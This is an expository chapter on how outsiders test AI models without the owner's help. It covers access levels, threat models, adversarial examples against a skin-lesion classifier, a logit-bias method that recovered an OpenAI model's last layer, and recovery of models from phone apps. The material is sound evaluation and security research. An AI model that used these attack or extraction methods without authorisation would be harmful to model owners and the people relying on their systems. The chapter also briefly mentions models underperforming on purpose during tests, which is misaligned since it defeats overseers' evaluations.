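# Testing AI Models Without the Owner's Cooperation: Access, Threat Models, Law and Ethics

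## Testers, owners and the models they test

Academics, government institutes, journalists and auditors all test AI models without the owner's help, and sometimes without the owner's permission. The owner is the company or person that holds the rights to the model and controls it. Some testers want to know whether a model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and others want to know how easily someone could make it fail on purpose. How much they can find out depends a great deal on how they get access to the model, and most cases fall into one of three situations.

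In one case, a hospital has licensed a program that sorts photographs of skin marks into "harmless", "suspicious" and "unclear". The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model it does not own. It hires an auditor (a tester who issues a formal finding for others to rely on) and hands over the only version it has, an encrypted file. The auditor can run the program on photographs and record its answers, but cannot read the file's contents. The software company that owns the program has not agreed to the test and may not know about it.

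A researcher can also download a model that its owner has published for anyone to take. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from the sharing site Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers, and sent no queries to Z.ai's service.

In the last case, a researcher opens an ordinary account with a chatbot company, accepts the public terms of use and sends the chatbot questions. The chatbot runs only on the owner's computers, and the researcher sees little besides its replies. The owner can log every question and close the account.

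### What is inside a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A small version of the hospital's classifier might take as input a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and ends with three numbers, one for each possible answer. The numbers it computes between the input and the answer are called activations.

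To set the weights, a training program feeds the classifier thousands of photographs that doctors have already sorted, measures how far off its answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Anyone who has the finished weights and the code for combining them has a working copy of the model.

The three final numbers are the logits. Suppose that for one photograph they are 2.0 for "suspicious", 1.0 for "harmless" and −1.0 for "unclear". A standard formula called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. The probabilities here are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Testers often call these probabilities scores, and sometimes use the same word for the logits. The label is the answer with the highest score, in this case "suspicious". A tester who receives only labels cannot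 tell this photograph from one for which the classifier gave "suspicious" a probability of 99.9%, although changing the classifier's answer is probably much harder for the second photograph.

A gradient is a list of slopes. The gradient of the "suspicious" logit with respect to the photograph has 3,072 entries, and each entry is how fast that logit rises or falls as one brightness value increases. Training also uses gradients, but takes the slopes with respect to the weights. Calculating an exact gradient requires working backwards through all the layers, so whoever computes it needs the weights.

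An application programming interface (API) is an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back. The classifier would be a hosted model if the software company kept it on its own machines and the hospital's computers sent each photograph to the company's API, which would return a label, perhaps with scores. The encrypted file is an opaque model, which the auditor has and can run but cannot readily inspect.

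A chatbot has the same parts on a much larger scale. Its input is text cut into short pieces, and it computes one logit for every piece that could come next. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The user normally sees only the finished text.

### Robustness and adversarial examples

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its input is disturbed, either by accident, as with a blurred lens, or on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology that the US standards agency NIST publishes, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. This definition doesn't limit the size of the modification, but the hospital would learn nothing about its classifier from a photograph that someone had painted over entirely.

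The missing limit appears in the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public benchmark of image classifiers. Write $x$ for the photograph (a list of 3,072 numbers), $y$ for its correct label, $f(x)_c$ for the logit that the classifier computes for answer $c$, and $\delta$ for a change to the photograph. Fix in advance a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. The change succeeds if

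$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

that is, if the highest logit now belongs to a wrong answer and the change stayed within the limit. A common choice for $\Delta$ is every change that moves no single brightness value by more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. For small photographs the benchmark sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale on which ordinary image files store brightness. Croce and colleagues rely on limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

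A slight change to every brightness value can alter the label because the effects add up. In the example above, "suspicious" led "harmless" by 1.0. Suppose the slope of this lead with respect to a typical brightness value has a size of 0.02, so that no single value has much influence. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 0.031, each in the direction that shrinks the lead, reduces it by roughly 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or 1.9. That is more than 1.0, so the label becomes "harmless", although the photograph looks the same to a doctor. The result is only an approximation because real classifiers are not linear, but it shows why a tester would like to have the gradient, which gives the direction in which to push each value.

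Robust accuracy measures this across a whole test set. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered photographs correctly, but for 35 of those 90, some allowed change leads to a wrong label. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 55%, because a photograph counts only if the label stays right under *every* allowed change. A thousand failed attempts to change the label don't prove that a photograph counts, since the next might work. As Croce and colleagues explain, computing the exact figure is generally infeasible, so testers run attacks (search procedures that look for a successful change) and report the share of photographs still labeled correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a poor attack leaves it too high, making the classifier look better than it is.

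For accidental disturbances such as blur or bad lighting, the benchmark averages accuracy over many types and strengths of damage, because nobody is choosing the worst case. With chatbots, people use "robustness" more loosely, often to mean how consistently a model still refuses a forbidden request when a user rephrases it.

### What an owner's cooperation consists of

Some owners do help testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, recommends a written agreement on access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluators' independence, and their legal protection. "Cooperation" here covers four separate things, each of which an owner can give or withhold.

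Permission is the owner's consent to the test. Access is what the tester can see or do, from reading labels to copying weights. Information means facts the tester cannot read directly from the weights or outputs about how the owner built and uses the model: training data, documentation and internal test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. A promise not to retaliate means the owner agrees not to sue the tester or shut the tester's account.

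Each of these can occur without the others. Open weights are the clearest case of access without much information. CAISI had every weight of GLM-5.2 but still had to work out which version Z.ai's own customers were using, something a helpful owner could have told it. The model exists in a full form and in a compressed one that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. CAISI chose the compressed form because Z.ai seemed to serve that one, and then reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to check its own set-up for errors.

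An owner can permit outside testing without giving testers access to its models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). More often, testers have access without permission. Anyone with an account can query a hosted chatbot, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also lists access and permission as separate needs of outside evaluators.

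When a company describes a model that it uses only internally, the public has information about the model but no access to it. Longpre and colleagues catalogued company policies in March 2024 and found that Anthropic had a researcher programme and a partial promise of legal protection, but no public API for its model. Google had a public API for Gemini but no researcher programme. These entries are out of date, but they show that whether a company cooperates in one way is a poor guide to whether it cooperates in others.

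The opening situations come apart along the same lines:

| Situation | Permission | Access | Information | Promise not to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted classifier from the hospital | The hospital's, not the owner's | Runs the file, cannot read it | Whatever manual came with the licence | None from the owner |
| Downloaded weights | A published licence, with its conditions | The weights and everything computed from them | Whatever the owner chose to publish | Usually none, though no account is at stake |
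| Hosted chatbot | Public terms, which may exclude the test | Text in, text out | Public documentation | Depends on the company's policy |

Time belongs on the list too, at least for invited testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an aspect of access separate from the model and the information. It reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with downloaded weights can spend a year testing. Someone querying a hosted chatbot has no formal deadline either, but the owner may replace the model halfway through.

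### Who does the testing, and why without the owner

Auditors usually distinguish tests by the company itself, by a contractor and by an independent third party, but they disagree on how to define these categories. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI auditing in the EU, defines a contractor as someone who works for the developer and a third party as someone who has no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also classifies auditors by who hired them, and counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties if the audited organisation does not pay them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows an older convention, in which "second party" audits include those done by a customer or by someone the customer hires. The hospital's auditor is therefore a third party under the EU study's definition and a second party under the older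 one.

The tester's tie to the model's owner is what matters for the question of cooperation. The hospital's auditor has no tie to the software company, so the company cannot reward a mild finding with more work. But the auditor depends on the hospital, which has already bought the classifier and may prefer a particular result.

A contractor to the owner tends to get better access but less freedom. *Embedded Assessments* warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. Control over publication is another pressure. In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators at the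 time. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) described open questions about how independent the field is.

Having no contract is not quite enough to make a tester independent, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue testing over time. A chatbot researcher with no contract can fail to meet the last two requirements, since the owner can withdraw the service. A tester with a downloaded copy of the model and enough computing power avoids this problem.

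The main reason to test without the owner is independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict of interest inside a company that must judge whether its product is too risky to release while it competes on speed and market position, with safety staff under pressure to approve early. A second reason is that the owner may refuse or never answer. Longpre and colleagues found that researcher access programmes often did not even notify the applicants they rejected. Many models are already used by patients or by millions of people, who may be harmed while testers wait for an invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not wait for one before testing GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, and in July 2026 it planned to test a third, Kimi K3, once its weights were public. The California report also points out that thousands of outsiders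 are willing to examine models, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose.

But some of what testers need can come only from the owner. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and by that definition nobody can audit a leading company's closed model against its will. An outsider can still carry out an assessment, their broader term for any activity that measures a system or checks a claim about it. They call assessments based on public products and information valuable but insufficient, and report that most third-party assessments are of this kind. In a small example of the difference, the GLM-5.2 study describes how CAISI tested the capabilities of closed American models using versions with some of the public versions' safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the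 models could do.

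## Access levels, from weights to labels

The measurements a tester can make depend first on what a single query returns. For the hospital photograph, for which the model computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the tester may get anything from a one-word label to full access to the model.

| Access level | What the tester gets for the photograph | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "suspicious" | Whether the answer is right |
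| Top-*k* scores, here with *k* = 1 | "suspicious", 70.5% | How far the leading answer is from certain |
| All scores | 70.5%, 26%, 3.5% | Which other answer comes closest, and how close |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers from the layers | What happened on the way to the answer |
| Gradients | 3,072 slopes for each logit | Which way to push each brightness value |
| Weights | All of the above, for any photograph | Freedom to change the model itself |

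At the lowest access level, a chatbot returns text instead of a label. Scores usually come as log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. In the example these are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so a tester with all the scores also has the logits, except for a constant that shifts all three equally and does not affect the answer.

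Access to scores can save a tester many queries. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of answering "yes" to a question. A tester who sees only text has to ask it about 900 times and count the replies to estimate that probability to within three percentage points (with 95% confidence). If the interface returns log-probabilities and the reply begins with "yes" or "no", one query is enough.

A tester with access to activations, the model's internal numbers, can train a small detector on them. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a possible way to catch a model that underperforms on purpose during tests. A tester with gradient access can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. With only scores, a tester can approximate it by changing each brightness value slightly in turn, but that takes 3,073 queries for a single small photograph.

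A tester who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples. This can bring out abilities that the owner's safety training had suppressed. Some owners sell fine-tuning as a service without showing customers any gradients, so the access levels are not strictly ordered.

Many authors use three coarser terms. Black-box access usually means outputs only, grey-box access means outputs plus some internal values, and white-box access means full access to weights, activations and gradients. But their definitions differ. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, counts access as black-box even when the attacker sees every score, while Charnock and colleagues count log-probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for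 an investigator who has logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model. The hospital would probably have grey-box access in this sense because of its own usage logs, even if it had never seen a score. Since the definitions vary, it is safer to state what a query returns than to rely on these terms.

### Queries, data, documents and time

Testers who receive only labels can still differ in how they may query the model. One may have to submit 1,000 photographs in a single batch, while another can send them one at a time and choose each based on the last answer. Only the second tester, whose queries are adaptive, can search step by step for a change that fools the classifier. The query budget also matters, because a tester limited to 500 queries cannot complete a search that needs 10,000.

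Related data can partly make up for limited access. A tester with plenty of similar photographs can train a stand-in classifier, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and try them on the target. Suya and colleagues grade such data by how much it overlaps with the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely) and by whether there is enough of it to train a decent model.

Documents and time also matter. Charnock and colleagues combine both with model access in levels AL1 to AL3, designed for outside tests of dangerous capabilities in language models, and match these levels to the access standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

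| Level | Model access | Model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or with filters off, and the model's raw reasoning text | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, the owner's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds settings used in deployment and a detailed account of the owner's test methods | At least 20 business days |
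| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, all logits and fine-tuning towards any goal the tester specifies | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

All these levels are defined for testing with the owner's help. A researcher with an ordinary chatbot account does not reach even AL1, because the public service has its filters on and comes with little documentation. A tester with downloaded weights has the model access of AL3 and no deadline, but may have less information than AL1 requires. Without the owner's cooperation, it makes more sense to report the three aspects separately than to assign an overall level.

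Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. A backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training) would remain very hard to find from outputs even if the tester had the whole dataset. The researchers allow some partial trade-offs. Log-probabilities, for example, reduce the random variation in results, so a test needs fewer samples to reach a firm conclusion. In January 2026 they judged AL2 to be clearly feasible for companies, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

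### Attacks sorted by the access they assume

More access should make a test stronger, but only if the attack uses it. Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks on image classifiers, from papers going back to 2014, and sorted them by what the attacker could query, what came back, and what related data the attacker had. They found no attacks for 12 of the 24 possible combinations. Those 12 include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that doesn't fully match the target's training data, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. Only one attack was designed for top-*k* scores, although many commercial interfaces returned them.

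They then tried to fill this last gap with a new attack adapted from Square Attack, a random search that normally uses all the scores. They tested it on a targeted task, in which the attack must make the classifier give one particular wrong answer. Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries and received only the label and its score. The new attack succeeded in over 30% of cases and clearly beat the one existing top-*k* attack, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both over most of the range.

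This looks odd, since anyone who has the top score also has the label and can ignore the score. Part of the explanation is that one score reveals little about a chosen target. If a tester is trying to turn "suspicious" into "unclear", the interface returns only the score for "suspicious" as long as that label leads. The tester can watch it fall, but cannot tell whether "unclear" or "harmless" is gaining. The tester can instead start from a different photograph that the classifier already labels "unclear" and move it gradually towards the suspicious one without losing the label. The target's score is then visible at every step, but Square Attack was not designed to work this way. It became even less effective with a fixed rule for when to shrink the change, and Suya and colleagues had to design a rule that adjusted itself after repeated failures. SignFlip also keeps the target label in first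 place throughout, but its designers built it to work without scores.

The difficulty largely disappears when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. The correct answer then stays on top until the attack succeeds, so its score is always visible, and most attacks designed for all the scores work unchanged. For a targeted attack with access to all the scores, Suya and colleagues report a success rate close to 100% with 10,000 queries, compared with 20% for the best label-only attack.

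So the experiment compared the attacks that existed in 2023, and doesn't show that the top score is worthless. Testers should run attacks written for their level of access and also those written for less. Someone who had used only the top-*k* attacks would have reported too high a robust accuracy.

### Cases that fit the levels badly

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. If a software company ships its classifier to run inside one, the tester has the whole model on their own machine but sees only what the program returns, which may be a label or all the scores. Each query reveals no more than a query to a hosted model would, but Suya and colleagues give this setup as their clearest example of unlimited queries. If the program takes a twentieth of a second per photograph, the tester can run 100,000 queries in less than an hour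 and a half, pays nothing for them, and has no account that the company could close.

The choice of attack also changes. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks: BayesOpt, which uses a lot of computation to choose each query, and RayS, which computes little and doesn't try to limit queries. BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS did far better when measured by running time, which is all an enclave tester needs to save. The hospital's encrypted file is similar only if the weights stay protected while the program runs. If the program decrypts them into ordinary memory, a skilled tester might be able to read them, and the access level then depends partly on what the tester is allowed to do.

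A query to a hosted chatbot reaches a system of which the model is only one part. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the text alone often won't show which. OpenAI's *Changelog* for its developer interface describes a monitoring system for GPT-6 Astra that runs alongside the model during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. A response may therefore depend on the tester's earlier queries as well as the current one. Tests of a hosted chatbot can show what a user would experience, but the results describe the whole system, and only for as long as it stays the same. OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" label in June, August, October and November 2026. In September it fixed an image-processing bug that had degraded two new models' understanding of pictures. Any tests of those models' robustness on photographs that week had partly measured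 the bug, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define white-box access to include the training data and the process that produced the model. By that definition, CAISI's access to GLM-5.2 was incomplete, because CAISI had the weights but not the training data. A tester with downloaded weights can compute any gradient and measure how the model responds to altered inputs, but cannot look up whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score might be partly due to memorization. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat their categories as rough shorthand because real access is often fragmentary.

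### How scores revealed part of the weights

Access to scores can also reveal some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models through the public interface, with OpenAI's permission.

Their method works because a language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of activations into a much longer list of logits. Suppose a classifier computes three logits from two activations, using a fixed table of weights. If two photographs give the logits (2, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1), a third may give their sum, (2, 2, 0), or another weighted sum of the two, but never (2, 2, 5). A tester who sees that every new result is a weighted sum of two earlier ones can conclude that the last layer has two inputs. Carlini and colleagues did the same with thousands of random prompts. On Pythia-1.4B,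 an open model they used as a check, the number of independent results stopped rising at 2,048, which is the true number of inputs to its last layer. A tester can also recover the layer's weights from the same logits, up to a change of coordinates.

No commercial interface they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the top five log-probabilities, but it also let users add a bias to the logit of any chosen word piece, a feature meant for steering the output. A large enough bias $B$ pushes an unlikely piece $i$ into the top five, where its log-probability $y_i$ becomes visible next to that of a reference piece $R$. Subtracting the two cancels the term that softmax applies to all pieces alike, which leaves

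$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B,$$

where $z$ stands for the original logits. Each query gives four such differences, and enough queries give the full list.

For the two small models, ada and babbage, extracting the whole layer cost less than $20 in queries. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's full layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version. One layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to extract the next. Still, anyone whose access included top-five scores and a bias setting in effect had access to some of the weights too.

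OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Withholding the scores alone would not have stopped the attack, because Carlini and colleagues could also recover logits from just the chosen word, by adjusting the biases until that word changed. This took about 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when scores were visible.

### What the main interfaces return in 2026

Access to scores has since become patchier, with both gains and losses. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which models return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* adds GPT-6 Astra, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, adds the Chinese company DeepSeek.

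| Model | Log-probabilities per word piece |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Up to 5, in some configurations |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |
| DeepSeek | Up to 20, though perhaps not for reasoning models |

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025 and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". But Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro without them four months later. It is unclear whether fear of extraction was the reason. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that 3.6 Flash also lacked them and asked whether this was a bug or a decision.

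Smaller providers vary just as much. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, could return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. The paper proposes using them to detect when a provider has changed a model without announcing it, possibly from a single output token. Testers who lose access to log-probabilities therefore lose a cheap way to notice that their target has changed.

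Documentation is an unreliable guide to which features a model supports. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, still describes both the option for 20 log-probabilities and the bias setting, with a general warning that support differs by model. Anthropic offers an interface for software written to work with OpenAI's, but it ignores requests for either feature, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, so a test script may run without an error and collect no scores. Testers also have less control over randomness than before. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature (the setting that makes replies more or less random), and recent Claude models reject any value below 1. Where these features are missing, a tester who wants to know how likely a reply is must ask the same question hundreds of times.

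Testers have found substitutes for missing access, but these measure something slightly different. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed the probability that a model gives to an answer chosen by the tester, but closed interfaces returned probabilities only for text the model had produced, if at all. The audit instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a yes-or-no question about each proposed answer and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which the paper describes as a weaker test. It also had to drop five results because "yes" or "no" was missing from the returned list.

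Hsiao asked models to state their confidence as a number. Warning them against overconfidence and making them argue both sides first more than halved the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. That makes stated confidence useful for grading texts, which was Hsiao's purpose. But the number is still text the model generates, so a tester who uses it as a score in a robustness test would first have to show that it changes when the underlying probabilities do.

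## Threat models and how they differ from the tester's access

A robustness result also depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers the first three. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system, to make it give wrong answers (as adversarial examples do), or to extract private information about the model or its training data. The attacker may know nothing about the system, everything about it, including the training data, or something in between. The taxonomy lists six capabilities. Four concern how the owner builds the model: control over training data, labels, weights or source code. The other two are control over the inputs to the finished model and the ability to send queries and read the answers.

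The taxonomy has no separate heading for the budget, although Vassilev and colleagues say the main challenge for attackers who see only outputs is reducing the number of queries. In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and industry security researchers, argue that every threat model should include both the attacker's and the defender's costs. They reason that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so a defence can only make success more expensive.

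### A complete example

Suppose that an insurer pays for the removal of a skin mark only if the hospital's classifier labels it "suspicious". A dishonest clinic wants to be paid for removing harmless ones. It sends its photographs to the hospital through a web page, which returns a label. A threat model for this clinic could look like this:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Change the label of a photograph from "harmless" to "suspicious" |
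| Knowledge | The three possible labels and 5,000 similar photographs, but not the weights or the training data |
| Capability | Change each of the 3,072 brightness values by at most 8/255 before sending the photograph, and read the label |
| Budget | 1,000 queries per photograph, one week of work and $500 of computing |

In the notation used earlier, the clinic succeeds with photograph $x$ if it finds a change $\delta$ for which

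$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c = \text{suspicious} \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255},$$

using no more than 1,000 queries. This is a targeted attack, since only one wrong answer is of any use to the clinic.

Under this limit, a brightness of 100 on the 255-step scale can become any of 17 values, from 92 to 108. With 3,072 brightness values, that allows about $10^{3780}$ different versions of one photograph, and the clinic can try 1,000 of them. Its chances depend on how well it chooses those 1,000, so knowledge of the model matters a great deal.

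Changing one number in the threat model can change the result a lot. In the rough calculation earlier, changes of 8/255 could reduce the correct label's lead by at most 1.9. At 16/255 the figure is 3.9, so a photograph with a lead of 3 would be safe under the first limit but not under the second. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 image classifiers with 15 attack methods and found that which of two defences was more robust could depend on the limit, and also on the number of steps the attack took. It therefore plotted accuracy over a range of limits, and again over a range of steps or queries, instead of reporting a single figure.

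A threat model should also specify where the attacker's input enters the system. The table assumes that the clinic controls the 3,072 numbers directly, but the hospital's software may accept a large photograph and shrink it first. The clinic would then control those numbers only indirectly and would need to know how the shrinking works. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to cover every component of the system. They describe an attack on the shrinking step that changes the picture's content as it gets smaller. The attack succeeds even though the model correctly labels the picture it receives.

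### Comparing the tester with the attacker

The tester's access is a known fact, while the attacker's access is an assumption. The hospital's auditor can record that they ran the encrypted file, saw only labels and tried 100,000 photographs. But they may also assume, for instance, that the clinic doesn't have the weights, and their results would be the same if the clinic did have them. The phrase "black-box test" is ambiguous because it can mean either that the tester saw only outputs or that the assumed attacker does.

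What a tester can conclude depends on how the two compare:

| Tester's access | If the tester's attacks succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| More than the attacker's | The weakness exists, but this attacker may be unable to find it | Fairly good evidence that this attacker would fail too |
| The same | This attacker could do it as well | Evidence only about attacks no better than the tester's |
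| Less than the attacker's | This attacker could do at least as much | Very little |

The table relies on the fact that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. Someone with the weights, for example, can ignore them and work from labels alone. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use this as a check on published results. If a model seems to withstand attackers who have its weights better than attackers who don't, something is wrong with the test. This can happen when a defence makes gradients useless for finding a successful change but doesn't remove the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and got round seven that relied on this effect. A tester with the weights therefore has one more reason to run label-only attacks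 too.

Suppose the auditor has the weights, and a gradient-based attack changes the label of 35 out of 90 photographs. The clinic may not be able to fool the classifier on that many. To estimate how many it could, the auditor can run a second attack using only labels and 1,000 queries per photograph. If this changes 6 labels, the auditor can report 35 for the worst case and 6 for the clinic. An auditor with access only to labels could not have produced the worst-case figure.

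Testers and attackers most clearly have equal access when a model's weights are open, since anyone can download the same GLM-5.2 weights that CAISI tested. A successful test attack therefore shows directly what others can do, but a failed one is weaker evidence of their limits, because an attacker may have a better method or ten times the computing power.

A tester with less access than the attacker can badly underestimate the danger. The experiment by Suya and colleagues showed this in the gap between label-only attacks and attacks that use all of the model's scores.

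A tester can also have more access than an attacker in one respect and less in another. The auditor with the encrypted file has no query limit but sees only labels, while someone attacking a hosted version might get every score but only 1,000 queries. The auditor can match the query limit by stopping early but cannot get the scores, so a failed attack is little evidence that the attacker would fail too. Some gaps exist only because the tester follows rules. A licence may forbid the auditor to open the file, but a criminal would probably ignore it.

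### The argument for at least the attacker's access

A tester who wants to claim that a model is robust should therefore have at least the access of the strongest plausible attacker. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Attackers sometimes get the weights, because someone leaks them or recovers them from a product.
2. Nobody outside the company can check that the weights are still secret.
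3. Attackers have more time than testers.
4. A failed attack says little about attackers with more access than the tester had.

The fourth premise follows from the comparison above. If the other three also hold, a test with less access can still find flaws, but it can't support a claim that there are none.

The second premise has a long history in cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole machine and lacks only the key. The principle allows a secret key because the key is short and its users can replace it quickly after a leak. A model's weights would make a poor key because the software company ships the same weights to every hospital, can't replace them without retraining and retesting the product, and may never find out that somebody has copied them. The auditor, who knows even less, can confirm that they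 cannot read the file but can't rule out that a former employee has a copy.

This shows that if a classifier is safe only while its weights are secret, then a claim that it is safe is partly a claim about the company's security, which the auditor hasn't tested. It doesn't show that any attacker has the weights. Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that analysing attackers with full knowledge tests a system against the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues, however, think defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth developing because such attackers are likely in practice, although some researchers say these defences violate Kerckhoffs's principle.

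An auditor may have only a few weeks, while a classifier may stay in use for years, and attackers can use methods invented after the audit. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, counted 18 proposed defences that three later papers had shown to be weaker than reported. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on the robustness of language models, write that later evaluations found most seemingly effective defences to be flawed. The first people to test those defences were often their designers, who had complete access to the models. So access makes each hour of searching more productive, but it doesn't make up for a short or careless search.

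Attackers do not always have more time than testers. Testers who have downloaded a model's weights have no deadline either, and the owner of a hosted model may cut off an attacker who sends a long series of unusual queries. Attackers' time also costs money, and they will stop when the gain is no longer worth the expense.

### Models recovered from phone apps

The best evidence for the first premise comes from phone apps, because many of them carry a complete model that runs on the phone. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models, which was the only form of protection the study counted. The researchers report recovering encrypted models in 66% of cases with deliberately simple tools. The recovered models were mostly commercial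 products, for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

Sun and colleagues also give a lower figure than 66%. They recovered 18 distinct models shared by 347 apps, which made up 43% of all apps with protected models. The 66% probably refers only to the apps they managed to run through their tools. If we add the 347 apps to the 602 unprotected ones, an outsider could get a model from about 65% of the 1,468 apps. With the 66% figure, it would be about 80%.

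A tester who has a model's file may still be unable to compute gradients. Many phone apps store models in a format that contains the weights but does not support computing gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, collected 244 such models from Google Play apps. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them into a form that allows gradient computation. Their tool, REOM, converted 92.6%, and in most cases the converted model's outputs were almost identical to the original's.

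They then compared two kinds of attack. Attacks that used a similar stand-in model succeeded 10.23% of the time. Attacks that used gradients from the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, with changes to the input one-hundredth the size. An auditor with only stand-ins would have reported that these models resisted about nine attacks in ten.

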